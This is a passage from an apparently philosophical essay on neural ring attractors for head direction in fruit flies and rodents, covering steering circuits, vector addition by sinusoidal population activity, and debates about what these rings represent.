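When Green and colleagues blocked the output of the shifting neurons, the bump no longer followed the fly's turns reliably in darkness, though it still followed a visible stripe. When they stimulated shifting neurons at one place in the bridge, the bump moved to the position predicted from the wiring.

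When Turner-Evans and colleagues used a similar block, the bump weakened, as their computer model predicted, but it often drifted when the model predicted less movement. In dissected brains, shifting neurons reliably excited compass neurons, but the connection in the other direction sometimes produced inhibition, so other cells must take part in the loop.

### Precision with few cells

The fly's ring has so few cells that it should have trouble holding every direction equally well. In the model by Turner-Evans and colleagues, with 54 compass neurons and 18 shifting neurons, the activity bump sticks when the fly turns more slowly than about 15° per second. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* (2020) simulated the circuits of the fly and the locust and found that the bump tended to settle at one of a fixed set of positions once the input stopped.

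Noorman and colleagues looked for signs that the ring holds only a few directions in flies walking in darkness. If it did, the bump should slide to the same few places whenever the fly stops, fail to follow slow turns, and move faster or slower depending on where it is. They found none of these signs in the flies that tracked their heading well. They also proved that a small network can hold any angle at certain strengths of excitation, which explains how this is possible but implies that the fly's connections need precise tuning.

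The connectome, a map of every neuron and synapse, provides a partial test. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) trained network models to hold a heading using the wiring of real fly brains. All the real wirings produced a nearly continuous ring attractor, with an error of at most 1.6° after 40 time steps. Turner-Evans and colleagues had suggested that widely branching cells called Δ7 supply the inhibition their model needs. Silencing these cells increased the error in all 31 trained networks, and 26 no longer qualified as ring attractors.

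The same study found that two reconstructions of the wiring can differ about as much as two individual flies do, and that such differences can stop a trained model from working. The connectome therefore supports the general design, but it probably does not record connection strengths precisely enough to explain how a living fly keeps its ring tuned.

### Comparing heading with a goal

To walk in a particular direction, a fly needs to know how far its heading is from that direction. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces a circuit that makes this comparison. The activity of FC2 cells follows the direction the fly is trying to go. Heading and goal are both in world-centred coordinates, as directions in the surroundings like north or south, and the circuit turns them into a command relative to the body, such as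 "turn left".

PFL3 and PFL2 cells compare the fly's heading with its goal. One set of PFL3 cells drives right turns and another drives left turns. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, found that these two sets and the PFL2 cells each receive a copy of the heading signal, shifted about 120° from the other two. Each population compares its copy with the same goal.

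A simplified calculation shows why the shifts matter. Suppose each population's drive equals the cosine of the angle between its copy of the heading and the goal. Suppose also that the right-turn cells' copy matches the goal when the fly faces 60° to the left of the goal, the left-turn cells' copy when the fly faces 60° to the right, and the PFL2 cells' copy when the fly faces directly away.

| Where the fly faces | Right-turn cells | Left-turn cells | Right minus left | PFL2 cells |
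|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 30° left of it | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| 90° left of it | 0.87 | −0.87 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 150° left of it | 0 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Directly away | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

When the fly faces left of its goal, the right-turn cells receive stronger drive, and the fly turns right until the two sides balance. But the difference between the sides is no greater when the fly is 150° off than when it is 30° off, so on its own it would turn the fly no more strongly for a large error than for a small one. The PFL2 cells compensate by strengthening the steering when the fly faces away from its goal. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021) gives a shift of about 90° in the PFL3 cells' wiring, which would change the numbers but not the pattern.

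According to *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025), the command can leave this part of the brain through strong pathways to DNa02, a neuron that projects to the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord and whose activity predicts large steering movements.

Mussells Pires and colleagues also manipulated the circuit. Activating FC2 cells at a chosen position made flies walk in a direction the experimenters had selected, and blocking the output of some PFL3 cells made them worse at keeping to an arbitrary direction.

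### How far the ring resembles a map

The PFL3 cells respond to the angle between two states, and the honeybee's dance has no counterpart to this response. The circular arrangement of the states therefore contributes to the fly's success in the way that Shea's theory requires. The two states belong to different populations, so one could object that neither population is a map on which the fly compares two places. But the comparison works only because both populations use the same circular arrangement, and Shea's definition allows the vehicles in a collection to be in different physical locations.

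Facchin's objection that place cells respond to too many things is weaker here. The fly's bump varies in brightness with turning speed, but its position followed heading in every visual scene that Seelig and Jayaraman tried. Positions on the ring therefore correspond nearly one-to-one with directions.

A network can store a heading without a regular ring. When *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* shuffled the wiring as much as possible, the trained networks still held a heading, but on a distorted loop. Persistent homology, a method for finding loops in a cloud of data points, did not classify it as a ring. A circuit that reads the heading and compares directions by fixed shifts would probably steer badly with such a loop, because equal steps along it would not represent equal angles. This suggests that structural similarity matters more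 for steering than for memory.

The steering command does not change when the heading and the goal rotate together, so steering only partly determines what the ring represents. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (2026) therefore calls the ring a compass if each neuron represents the same direction over the times and distances that matter for a piece of behaviour, even if the directions change before the next one.

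The best evidence that the ring guides action comes from experiments that moved the bump. Kim and colleagues moved it in ten flies that were steering steadily by a visible stripe. The flies turned significantly more than in control periods, and their turns became more variable as the displacement increased. Green and colleagues stimulated neurons that shift the bump and noticed that flies sometimes then turned in the direction that would bring it back. The stimulation had not changed the direction the fly was facing, so a fly that had been on course would turn away from its goal.

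One would expect this if the bump misrepresented the fly's heading. On the rival reading, the bump represents a running total of turning signals, so the shifted bump can count as accurate because the stimulation imitates such a signal. But that reading does not explain why the turn would take the fly off course. A laser aimed at the compass neurons makes the bump wrong on either reading. The behavioural evidence is modest, since Green and colleagues saw the corrective turns only occasionally and did not pursue them in that study. Gładziejewski's condition of action guidance requires that flies with a more accurate ring reach their goals more often, but neither experiment measured this.

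Decoupled use is the hardest condition for the ring to meet. During a pause in darkness, the bump persists without new signals about direction, but this alone does not show that the fly uses it. When Kim and colleagues created a bump in darkness, they reported no significant effect on the fly's behaviour. *Coordination through Inhibition* (2021) offers some indirect support with a model of how flies remember the position of a landmark that has disappeared. Without its bump, the model has no reference to that position and can no longer aim at it. Even after the landmark disappears, however, any turn the fly makes affects the ring at once.

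The goal signal is a better candidate for decoupling. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (2026) studied flies that left an odour plume and later returned to it. Before the flies turned back, their FC2 cells already signalled the direction of the plume's edge. The ring tracks only the current heading, but the PFL3 cells need that heading to act on the goal signal, so the ring still helps the fly reach something it no longer senses.

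## How the fly adds vectors with sinusoidal activity

A fly does not always move in the direction it faces. Wind can carry it sideways in flight, and on the ground it sometimes backs away from a threat. If it worked out its path from its heading alone, it would then lose track of where it was. Its brain contains another bump that follows the direction of travel, and a small circuit positions that bump by adding vectors (quantities with a length and a direction). Researchers can therefore compare what the neurons do with a specific mathematical operation, which a tuning curve does not allow.

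### A vector as a wave of activity

Take eight neurons labelled with angles 45° apart, and let the neuron with label x fire at the rate

b + A cos(x − φ)

The baseline b is the same for every neuron and only keeps the rates above zero. The rest of the formula describes a wave across the neurons with amplitude A and phase φ, the label at which the wave peaks. This pattern can encode a vector of length A that points towards φ. The formula resembles the cosine tuning curve, but it gives the rates of many neurons at one moment rather than one neuron's rate for many directions.

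Adding the waves neuron by neuron adds the vectors. Someone who walks 3 metres north and then 4 metres east ends up 5 metres from the start, in a direction 53.1° clockwise from north. The corresponding waves are

3 cos(x) + 4 cos(x − 90°) = 5 cos(x − 53.1°)

and at five of the neurons, without the baseline, they have these values:

| Neuron's label | 3 cos(x) | 4 cos(x − 90°) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
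| 0° | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 45° | 2.12 | 2.83 | 4.95 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 135° | −2.12 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| 180° | −3.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 |

Among the neurons, the sum is largest at 45° and larger at 90° than at 0°, so the wave peaks a little beyond 45°, at 53.1°, even though no neuron has that label. The method works because A cos(x − φ) equals (A cos φ) cos x + (A sin φ) sin x. The bracketed terms are the vector's north and east components. Adding two waves adds their north components together and their east components together, which is how vectors are added on paper.

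The addition works because two sinusoids of the same frequency always add up to another sinusoid. Two narrow bumps 90° apart would instead add up to two peaks, neither of them at 53.1°. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* suggests that this is why the Δ7 cells reshape the fly's heading bump into a sinusoid before other cells use it.

Theorists proposed representing vectors as sine waves long before anyone found this in a fly. In 1991, John O'Keefe proposed that rats might encode the angle and distance of a landmark in the phase and amplitude of a sine wave. Touretzky, Redish and Wan (1993), in *Neural representation of space using sinusoidal arrays*, replaced that wave in time with a wave across an array of simulated spiking neurons, and showed that such arrays can perform the vector operations efficiently. In 1995, Wittmann and Schwegler modelled an insect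 that multiplies its compass signal by its forward speed and adds up the results, a method that works only if the insect never moves sideways.

Stone and colleagues removed that restriction in a 2017 model of the bee, using one neuron tuned to forward-left movement and another to forward-right. According to *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, their model represents the way home as a sinusoid across two sets of eight columns of cells, with the direction in its phase and the distance in its amplitude.

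### From the body's frame to the world's

A fly's direction of travel in the world is its heading plus its direction of movement relative to its body. A fly that faces east (90°) and slides to its right (another 90°) travels south (180°). Two studies published side by side worked out how the fly computes this sum: *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation* (Lyu, Abbott and Maimon, 2022) and *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space* (Lu, Behbahani and colleagues). "Allocentric" means relative to the world instead of the body.

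The answer appears in the hΔB cells, 19 neurons in the fan-shaped body, a structure next to the ellipsoid body. Their main inputs for this purpose are 40 PFNd cells and 20 PFNv cells, which receive signals in the left and right halves of the protocerebral bridge. That makes four populations, and each one carries a component vector. The calculation has four steps:

1. *Copying.* The compass neurons pass the heading bump to all four populations, so all four waves start with the same phase.
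2. *Scaling.* Signals about the fly's own movement raise or lower each wave. The left and right PFNd waves are tallest when the fly moves forward-left and forward-right. The left and right PFNv waves are tallest when it moves backward-right and backward-left.
3. *Shifting.* The PFN cells' axons reach the fan-shaped body about an eighth of its width to one side, which amounts to 45°. PFNd cells mainly contact the output end of the hΔB cells, so their waves peak 45° either side of the heading. PFNv cells contact the input end, half the structure's width away, which adds another 180° and puts their peaks 135° either side of the heading.
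4. *Adding.* The hΔB cells sum the four waves.

For a fly that faces east and slides to its right at 10 centimetres per second, an idealised version of the circuit would produce these vectors:

| Population | Axis relative to the head | Length | Direction in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left PFNd | 45° left of forward | 0 | 45° |
| Right PFNd | 45° right of forward | 7.1 | 135° |
| Left PFNv | 135° right of forward | 7.1 | 225° |
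| Right PFNv | 135° left of forward | 0 | 315° |

The two vectors of length 7.1 add up to a vector of length 10 pointing south (180°). If the fly walked backwards instead, the two PFNv vectors would have length 7.1 and the sum would point west.

*Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* explains that the cells can signal only when their voltage rises, so they cannot represent negative components. The fly therefore needs one population for each end of its two axes. In the recordings, each population's amplitude rises and falls around a baseline instead of dropping to zero as in the table. The baselines of opposed populations roughly cancel.

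Scaling requires neurons to multiply a heading signal by a speed signal, although modellers usually assume that neurons add their inputs. Lu and colleagues recorded the voltage of individual PFNd cells and found that their firing rose more steeply with speed when the fly faced the cell's preferred heading, as multiplication would predict. The firing also tended to precede the fly's movement, by a median of 18 milliseconds, so part of the signal probably comes from copies of motor commands rather than from the senses.

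### Telling travel from heading

When a fly walks forward, its direction of travel matches its heading, so a bump that follows one also follows the other. Lyu and colleagues separated the two in tethered flying flies. A bright dot high on a surrounding screen acted like a sun, moving as the fly tried to turn, while dimmer dots below streamed past as if the fly were being carried in one of six directions. The angle between the compass bump and the hΔB bump matched the simulated direction of travel relative to the body. Across 13 flies, the hΔB bump differed from the inferred direction of travel by about 10° (root-mean-square) and from the heading by about 109°.

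Lu and colleagues showed flies walking on a ball a dark object looming ahead. Some flies backed away, and their hΔB bump typically jumped halfway across the fan-shaped body. The largest displacement averaged about 180° over 28 retreats in 10 flies. The compass bump did not jump in the 22 retreats where they recorded it, so a sudden change of heading cannot explain the result.

In Rockefeller University's *How a fly's brain calculates its position in space*, Gaby Maimon describes the hΔB cells as the first known to signal an animal's direction of movement in a world-centred frame. Lyu and colleagues point out that mammals may have such cells too. These cells would look much like head-direction cells unless an experiment made the animal sidestep or walk backwards.

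### Changing the component vectors

Lyu and colleagues then altered the vectors. For technical reasons, they watched the bump in PFR cells, which get their largest direct input from hΔB cells. The PFR bump also followed the direction of travel.

| Manipulation | Intended effect on the vectors | What the PFR bump did |
|---|---|---|
| Block the compass neurons' output | Cut all four off from the heading | Persisted, but no longer followed the landmark |
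| Silence PFNv cells | Shorten the two backward vectors | Stayed closer to the compass bump |
| Silence cells that inhibit PFNv cells | Lengthen the two backward vectors | Moved to about 180° from the compass bump |
| Excite cells that inhibit PFNd cells | Shorten the two forward vectors | Moved to about 180° from the compass bump, on average |

All four results are consistent with the vector account, but also with a cruder one in which PFNd and PFNv cells just pull the bump in opposite directions. In the last three experiments, the researchers also had to exclude about 70% of the flies for flying poorly, so those results come from a select group.

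The recordings with six directions of simulated travel are a stricter test of the arithmetic. Lyu and colleagues took four cosines, shifted them by 45° and 135° to either side, multiplied them by amplitudes measured in the PFN cells, and added them. The calculation had no adjustable parameters, yet the peak of the sum fell very close to the measured hΔB bump in every direction. Because the calculation assumed equal weight for the four populations, the researchers repeated it with shifts and connection strengths from the connectome, and the agreement held. PFNd cells make far more synapses onto hΔB cells than PFNv cells do, but many of the PFNd synapses are at the opposite end of the hΔB cell and partly cancel the rest.

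Lu and colleagues used the connectome to build a similar model that included each neuron. Its bump tracked the direction of travel, but less well when they removed the left–right shift in the wiring. Removing either PFNd or PFNv cells impaired this tracking even more.

The evidence is weaker for length than for angle. If the hΔB wave encodes a full velocity, its amplitude should grow with speed in every direction of travel. Both groups found that it grows mainly when the fly travels roughly in the direction it faces. Lyu and colleagues say this complicates reading the wave as a full travel vector, though later cells could correct for the unevenness.

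### What the addition shows about content

The correspondence in this circuit has a simple form. If f assigns a vector to each pattern of activity, then for any two patterns p and q,

f(p + q) = f(p) + f(q)

The plus sign on the left stands for an operation that neurons carry out: hΔB cells sum their synaptic inputs. This weakens Newman's objection that one can always invent a relation to make two structures match, because the relation here is already present in the circuit. The summation is also better evidence than tuning curves, which would show that hΔB activity varies with the direction of travel, but not how that activity should change when one of the inputs does.

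Yet the equation also holds for many other assignments. For example, we could double the east component of every vector that f assigns. The walk of 3 metres north and 4 metres east would become 3 north and 8 east, and the two parts would still add up correctly, to a vector that points to 69.4° instead of 53.1°. To rule out this assignment, we need to know that the component waves all shift by 30° when the fly turns by 30°. Under the stretched assignment, the vectors would turn unevenly and change length as the fly turned. This still doesn't fix the unit of length or rule out a constant rotation of all the vectors. Lyu and colleagues fixed the rotation by assuming that the compass bump signals heading and aligning it with the landmark.

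A more troubling problem is that the equation does not determine what the vectors represent, since forces, displacements and wind velocities all add in the same way. This ambiguity could arise in practice in the fly, because Lyu and colleagues expect that hundreds of other PFN cells could use the same method to convert other angles from body to world coordinates.

Frances Egan has long used a similar example, Shadmehr and Wise's model of how people reach for and grasp an object they can see. *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* discusses the model, in which the motor system subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan (2026) sees little point in asking whether the structures involved really represent particular vectors, because describing them that way simply follows from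 describing the mechanism as one that computes vector subtraction. Egan could accept every result from the fly on the same terms. The circuit computes a vector sum, and "direction of travel" is the gloss that connects the sum to the fly's behaviour. The match between neural and mathematical addition supports the computational half of this interpretation, which Egan already accepts.

Oron Shagrir doubts that the two halves can be separated so neatly. A gate whose output is high whenever either input is high computes "or" if high voltage means true, and "and" if low voltage means true. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes two settings in which the same gate helps produce movement. Only the "or" reading explains the movement in the first setting, and only the "and" reading explains it in the second. If he is right, even the mathematical function depends on facts outside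 the mechanism.

The history of the PFN cells gives some support to this. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* compares models that use essentially the same cell types and connections. In one, left and right PFN cells supply shifted copies of the compass bump, and in another they help accumulate a memory of the path. The wiring fits both models, so recordings from living flies were needed to show that PFNd and PFNv activity changes with the fly's current movement. Lu and colleagues found no sign that these cells accumulate anything.

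The inputs further narrow what the hΔB bump could represent. Lyu and colleagues recorded flies walking in complete darkness, where no image flows across the eye, and the bump still moved away from the compass bump when the flies went backwards or sideways. This counts against the idea that the bump represents image flow, which could otherwise explain its movement in a tethered fly that sees moving dots while flying in place. In both situations, the signals normally indicate which way the fly is travelling. If the bump represents travelling direction, it misrepresents the stationary tethered fly as moving. But it could still represent only the sum of whatever movement signals arrive, like the running total in the rat's ring, in which case it is accurate.

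The choice between them depends on what the fly uses the signal for, and there is little evidence about that. The steering circuit that Mussells Pires and colleagues traced compares the goal with the heading, not with the direction of travel. Both groups suspect that later cells add up the hΔB signal to track the fly's position, but neither identified those cells.

Neither study moved the hΔB bump itself and then measured where the fly went. Lu and colleagues came closest, with a behavioural experiment in a dark, ring-shaped channel. For five minutes, they activated the flies' sugar-sensing neurons whenever a fly entered one zone. After the activation stopped, normal flies wandered off, came back round, and often searched back and forth around that zone. Flies with suppressed PFNd cells also searched, but frequently in the wrong place. This error would be expected if the fly relied on the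 component vectors to represent its actual movement, but PFNd cells are inputs to the sum, so suppressing them does not test the bump directly.

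## The head-direction ring in rodents

Nobody has found a physical ring of compass neurons like the fly's in rats or mice. Theorists proposed a ring in the 1990s to explain how individual head-direction cells behaved, but it took more than 20 years for anyone to show directly that the cells' joint activity forms a ring.

### Head-direction cells in a moving rat

Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990), in *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats*, gave the first detailed account of the cells that Ranck had reported in 1984. Their rats searched for food pellets in a grey cylinder 76 centimetres across, with a white card on the wall as the main landmark. A camera tracked two small lights on the rat's head to record its position and direction 60 times a second. Of the 239 cells they recorded in the postsubiculum, a region near the hippocampus, 61 were head-direction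 cells.

They analysed 24 of these cells in detail. Each had one preferred direction, and its firing rate fell almost linearly on either side, reaching a very low background rate roughly 40° away. The cells kept their preferences whether the rat was eating, grooming or sitting still, and even when an experimenter carried it.

Taube and colleagues checked whether a cell's preferred direction depended on where the rat stood by dividing the floor into 12 equal areas and plotting a tuning curve for each. The 12 preferred directions were almost parallel, whereas they would have converged on the card if the cell fired whenever the rat faced it.

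The preferred directions of the 24 cells covered the circle evenly, but they did not follow the cells' positions in the tissue. Twice, a single electrode recorded two head-direction cells at once, so the cells in each pair were close together. Their preferred directions differed by 96° in one pair and 150° in the other. Two pairs is a small sample, but the researchers also found no steady change in preferred direction with electrode depth. If neighbouring cells need not prefer similar directions, a ring can appear only in the space of population activity.

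### The models that predicted a ring

Early recordings of pairs of cells suggested that the population works as a unit. Skaggs and colleagues note that whenever researchers had recorded two head-direction cells together, anything that rotated the preferred direction of one rotated that of the other by the same amount. This would be a strange coincidence if each cell followed its own cue, but it is expected if all the cells share one bump, because a change in the offset then affects them all equally.

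The model by Skaggs and colleagues moves the bump with an early version of the copy-and-offset design, using two groups of "rotation cells" much like the shifting neurons later found in the fly. A rotation cell fires only when it receives input at the same time from the head-direction cell at its own position and from the vestibular system (the balance organs of the inner ear and their pathways), which signals that the head is turning. Skaggs and colleagues draw each group of cells as a circle but explain that the cells are not arranged this way in the brain.

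The model requires cells that fire only when the rat is both facing a particular direction and turning a particular way, and researchers had already recorded some in the cortex. It also predicts that hot or cold water in the rat's ears, which stimulates the vestibular system, will make the bump circle the ring repeatedly in the dark. Each head-direction cell should then fire in periodic bursts.

Kechen Zhang's theory, published in 1996, showed how a bump can move without changing shape. Let W(θ) be the strength of the connection between two cells whose preferred directions differ by θ, and let U(θ) be the input to each cell when the bump is at rest. When the animal turns, Zhang adds a second set of connections, γW′(θ), where W′ is the slope of W and γ depends on the speed of the turn. The cells then receive an extra input of γU′(θ), which is proportional to the slope of the bump itself. Adding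 a little of a curve's slope to the curve slides it sideways:

U(θ) + εU′(θ) ≈ U(θ + ε)

for a small angle ε. The bump therefore keeps its shape and moves at a speed of γ/τ, where τ is again the time constant of the cells. The cosine and sine connections in the six-neuron ring follow this rule, since the slope of a cosine is a sine with its sign reversed.

### Finding the ring without tracking the head

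In 2019, a team led by Rishidev Chaudhuri and Ila Fiete looked for the ring in recordings from seven mice. The cells were in the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus, which passes the head-direction signal on to the cortex. The mice foraged freely, and the team used every cell recorded there, whether or not it had direction tuning. The sessions that allowed good decoding had between 9 and 50 cells. The method worked as follows:

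1. *Plot the activity.* Convert the spikes into firing rates, smoothed over about a tenth of a second, and take square roots so that random variation is about the same at high and low rates. Each moment becomes a point.
2. *Identify the shape.* Persistent homology found one lasting loop and no sign of a torus.
3. *Fit a closed curve.* Place about 12 points among the data, join them with straight lines, and adjust them until the curve runs close to the data without being needlessly long.
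4. *Mark off angles.* Starting anywhere on the curve, give each position an angle in proportion to its distance along the curve, with the full length counting as 360°.
5. *Decode.* For each moment, find the nearest position on the curve and read off its angle.

None of these steps uses the direction of the mouse's head. To compare the recovered angle with the camera's measurement, the team had to choose the starting point and direction round the curve that gave the best match, but they did not stretch or compress any part of it. The recovered angle then followed the head closely. Tuning curves rebuilt from it captured about 71% of the variance of tuning curves made in the usual way. The more detailed analyses covered only the three mice with root-mean-square decoding errors below about 29°, so they describe the best recordings.

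The match also shows that equal distances along the ring correspond to equal turns of the head. If half of the ring's length covered only 90° of head directions, a quarter turn would look like a half turn. A path integrator needs this regularity because the same turning signal has to move the activity by the same angle from any starting direction. The regularity is less surprising if the cells' preferred directions cover the circle evenly and their tuning curves have similar widths, as in the rats that Taube and colleagues studied.

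In one mouse, the recovered angle accounted for about 94% of the variation that cells shared, compared with about 75% for the measured direction of the head. The recovered angle has an advantage because it comes from the same neural recordings. But the team suggests other possible reasons for the gap. The ring may sometimes hold a mistaken estimate, it may hold the direction of the head slightly earlier or later, or the camera's measurements may be off. Only a mistaken estimate would be misrepresentation. A ring that represents where the head is about to point can be accurate even if the head currently points elsewhere.

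In an article by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Edvard Moser, a neuroscientist outside the team, says that earlier evidence for such a ring was only indirect. Fiete adds that the circuit encodes head direction and no other aspect of the animal's behaviour. The ring was no thicker than random spiking would make it, which supports this claim, although that noise could hide a small effect.

Later work suggests that a single angle doesn't fully describe the activity of head-direction cells. Hijazi, Jiang and colleagues, in *Diversity and sensorimotor specialization of head direction cells in the mouse thalamus*, start from evidence that the nucleus contains distinct groups of head-direction cells, with different projections and firing patterns. UT Austin's *The Brain's Internal Compass is More Complex Than Once Thought* reports that head-direction cells become less active when a mouse sees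 a confusing shift in its surroundings, perhaps to help it reorient quickly. This drop in activity would change the size of the ring as well as the position on it.

### Evidence that activity returns to the ring

A ring in the data does not by itself establish a ring attractor, so the team also examined how the activity moved. They divided activity space into small regions and averaged the movements through each one. If the ring is an attractor, movements in the two directions along it should roughly cancel, while the average movement off the ring should be larger and point back towards it. They found this pattern in recordings from sleep, when head movements do not drive the cells.

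This is weaker evidence than the laser experiments provide for the fly, because the researchers did not push the activity off the ring themselves. If a cell happens to fire a few extra spikes, the recorded point briefly leaves the ring and then returns, even if no connections pull it back. The ring's persistence during sleep is harder to explain as noise. Khona and Fiete argue that neuroscientists can now rigorously claim that the brain builds and uses attractor networks, but Fiete also helped lead the mouse study, so their assessment is not independent.

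The study also does not establish which part of the brain generates the ring, or whether the thalamus sustains it alone or with other areas. An abstract on World Wide, a site that lists scientific talks, discusses whether the thalamic cells get their organisation from a structure upstream. If they do, the ring in the thalamus may be copied from that structure.

### Whether anatomy is better evidence of function

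The philosopher Elber-Dorozko argues in *What can be inferred from a ring in the fly brain* that the fly's anatomical ring supports a claim about function much better than the mouse's abstract ring does. The argument starts from inference to the best explanation, in which evidence supports the hypothesis that best explains it. Neural data can therefore show that some cells have the function of representing head direction only if that function explains the data.

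Many scientists and philosophers take a part's function to be its current causal role in some ability of the whole system. Elber-Dorozko objects that this kind of function cannot explain the data. People use mercury in thermometers because it expands when heated, but that use does not explain why it expands. Likewise, cells can contribute to navigation because they are tuned to head direction, but that contribution does not explain their tuning. A history of selection could explain it, and teleological theories of content also appeal to such a history.

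In the fly, direction-tuned cells form a physical ring in the order of their preferred directions. Elber-Dorozko finds it hard to imagine how this could arise unless selection had shaped the structure to represent head direction. In the mouse, head-direction cells are scattered among cells with other sensitivities, and a cell's location does not reveal its preferred direction. They might belong to a larger population with some other role in navigation, and their direction tuning could be a by-product of that role. Elber-Dorozko concedes that both rings could play the same causal role, and concludes that only a historical view of function explains why the fly's ring is more convincing as a representation of head direction.

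The mouse may still meet this standard of evidence. A ring attractor is unlikely to arise by chance, wherever its cells lie, so it calls for a historical explanation. Its connections must be nearly the same from every position on the ring, or, as Skaggs and colleagues warn, the bump will favour a few directions. The by-product hypothesis would also have to explain why equal turns correspond to equal lengths of the ring and why the cells stay coordinated in sleep. Chen and colleagues call the rodent system "functionally isomorphic" to the insect one, because in both an attractor holds the direction, self-motion updates it and landmarks correct it. A shared task would naturally explain such similar dynamics in such different brains, although part of the similarity may come from researchers using the same models for both.

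An orderly anatomical layout suggests that the cells encode some kind of angle, but only recordings can show which one. The fly's hΔB and FC2 cells both form orderly arrays, for example, but the hΔB bump follows the direction of travel and the FC2 bump follows the goal. Even when the angle is known, a physical ring could carry further information in the size or shape of its bump.

Elber-Dorozko asks how the mouse's cells acquire the right connections if their locations do not guide them, and recommends studies of development, which may provide part of the answer. Bassett, Wills and Cacucci (2018), in *Self-Organized Attractor Dynamics in the Developing Head Direction Circuit*, recorded groups of head-direction cells in the thalamus of rat pups. Before the pups' eyes open, these cells give an unstable signal. Bassett and colleagues traced the instability to a turning signal that is too weak,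 so the decoded direction moves less than the head does. This suggests that the cells already work together as a ring before the pups can see any landmarks.

Elber-Dorozko also doubts that models of cognition can be tested by their predictions about neurons, because nobody knows in advance how neurons will implement them. The ring models are a counterexample, since they predicted the shape of the population activity without predicting where the cells would lie. But Elber-Dorozko is right that a failure to find the ring would have counted for little, because theorists could have said that the team had recorded in the wrong place.

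For theories that tie content to use, it matters more whether anything downstream depends on the ring. Place cells sometimes fire at the same spot in each of several similar compartments, as if the compartments were one place. *Lesions of the Head Direction Cell System Increase Hippocampal Place Field Repetition* reports that damage to the head-direction system made this more common, and concludes that the system helps the hippocampus tell apart compartments that face different ways. But a lesion removes the signal, so it cannot show that displacing the signal by 20° would cause a 20° error in the hippocampus. The evidence on this point is stronger in the fly because researchers moved its bump and watched the fly turn; the shape of the ellipsoid body has little to do with the strength of that evidence.

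### Inferring representations from behaviour

In *The Evidence for Representations*, Aizawa finds that neuroscientists first propose an unobserved state because it would explain behaviour, and then connect the proposal with recordings from single cells. This reasoning does not depend on how the cells are laid out. For example, in 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats have cognitive maps, which would explain how they find their way through mazes. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded cells in the hippocampus that they took to represent the rat's position.

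Aizawa calls the first step abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis because it explains some evidence. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner considered such explanations empty because we can invent whatever inner ideas the behaviour seems to require. Aizawa replies that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's Nobel Prize-winning research also relied on abduction, so a general ban on it would exclude some of the work scientists value most.

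The case for a head-direction ring has a similar structure. Skaggs and colleagues start from behavioural evidence that many species, including rats and humans, have an internal sense of direction, then consider which cells might provide it. By this reasoning, if cells in the fly or the mouse would explain the animal's sense of direction, that supports the view that they provide it, however they are arranged.

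Elber-Dorozko agrees that scientists reason in this way but points out that they are using the animal's ability to navigate to support a claim about what its cells represent. Elber-Dorozko wants to know how facts about the cells can support a theory of how the animal navigates. Both inferences may be sound, and a full case for the ring would probably use both.

Unlike inference to the best explanation, abduction as Aizawa defines it provides no method for choosing between rival explanations. A ring that represents the direction of the head in the room would explain why a rat usually finds its way back in the dark, but so would a ring that represents the running total of the rat's turns. Aizawa acknowledges that there is not yet a theory of how to combine behavioural evidence with single-cell recordings.

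Some philosophers hope to avoid this problem by arguing that neuroscientists can observe and manipulate representations directly. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, rejects that argument and holds that our commitment to representations depends on how well the evidence supports the theories that include them. For example, the plot of the mouse's ring shows that one angle describes most of the cells' joint activity, but calling that angle the mouse's estimate of its heading adds a theory about where the activity comes from and what the rest of the brain does with it.

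## How landmarks fix which direction a ring state stands for

To compare the ring from the mouse recordings with the camera's measurements, researchers had to choose a starting point and a direction round the ring. A ring looks the same after any rotation or reflection, so its shape does not determine which state stands for north, or whether the next state round stands for a direction east or west of north. An animal that uses its ring to find its way among familiar landmarks needs some connection between the ring and the world that determines both.

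### Eight states, sixteen mappings

Number the states of a small ring from 0 to 7 in order. There are 40,320 ways to pair them with the eight main compass directions. Suppose we keep only the pairings in which neighbouring states go with neighbouring directions. State 0 can go with any of the eight directions. State 1 must then go with the direction on one side of it or the other, and after that every remaining state has only one place left. This gives 8 × 2 = 16 mappings, all of the form

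direction of state k = a + 45°k  or  a − 45°k

where a is the direction that goes with state 0, measured clockwise from north. Three of the sixteen look like this:

| State | a = 0°, plus sign | a = 90°, plus sign | a = 0°, minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | north | east | north |
| 1 | north-east | south-east | north-west |
| 2 | east | south | west |
| 3 | south-east | south-west | south-west |
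| 4 | south | west | south |
| 5 | south-west | north-west | south-east |
| 6 | west | north | east |
| 7 | north-west | north-east | north-east |

The second mapping is a rotation of the first, and the third is its mirror image. All of them preserve angles as well as neighbourhood, since states two steps apart always map to directions 90° apart. Answering Newman's objection by fixing the relevant relation in advance would therefore still leave sixteen candidates. In a continuous ring, *a* can take any value, and if the mapping only has to preserve neighbourhood, it can also stretch some parts of the ring and squeeze others.

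Two observations are enough to determine the mapping. If the activity moves from state 2 to state 3 when the animal turns 45° clockwise, the sign must be plus, which eliminates the eight mirror images. If state 3 is active when the animal faces south, the offset a must be 45°. The animal's own turning signals can determine the sign, but a landmark is needed to determine a.

### Rotating the landmark

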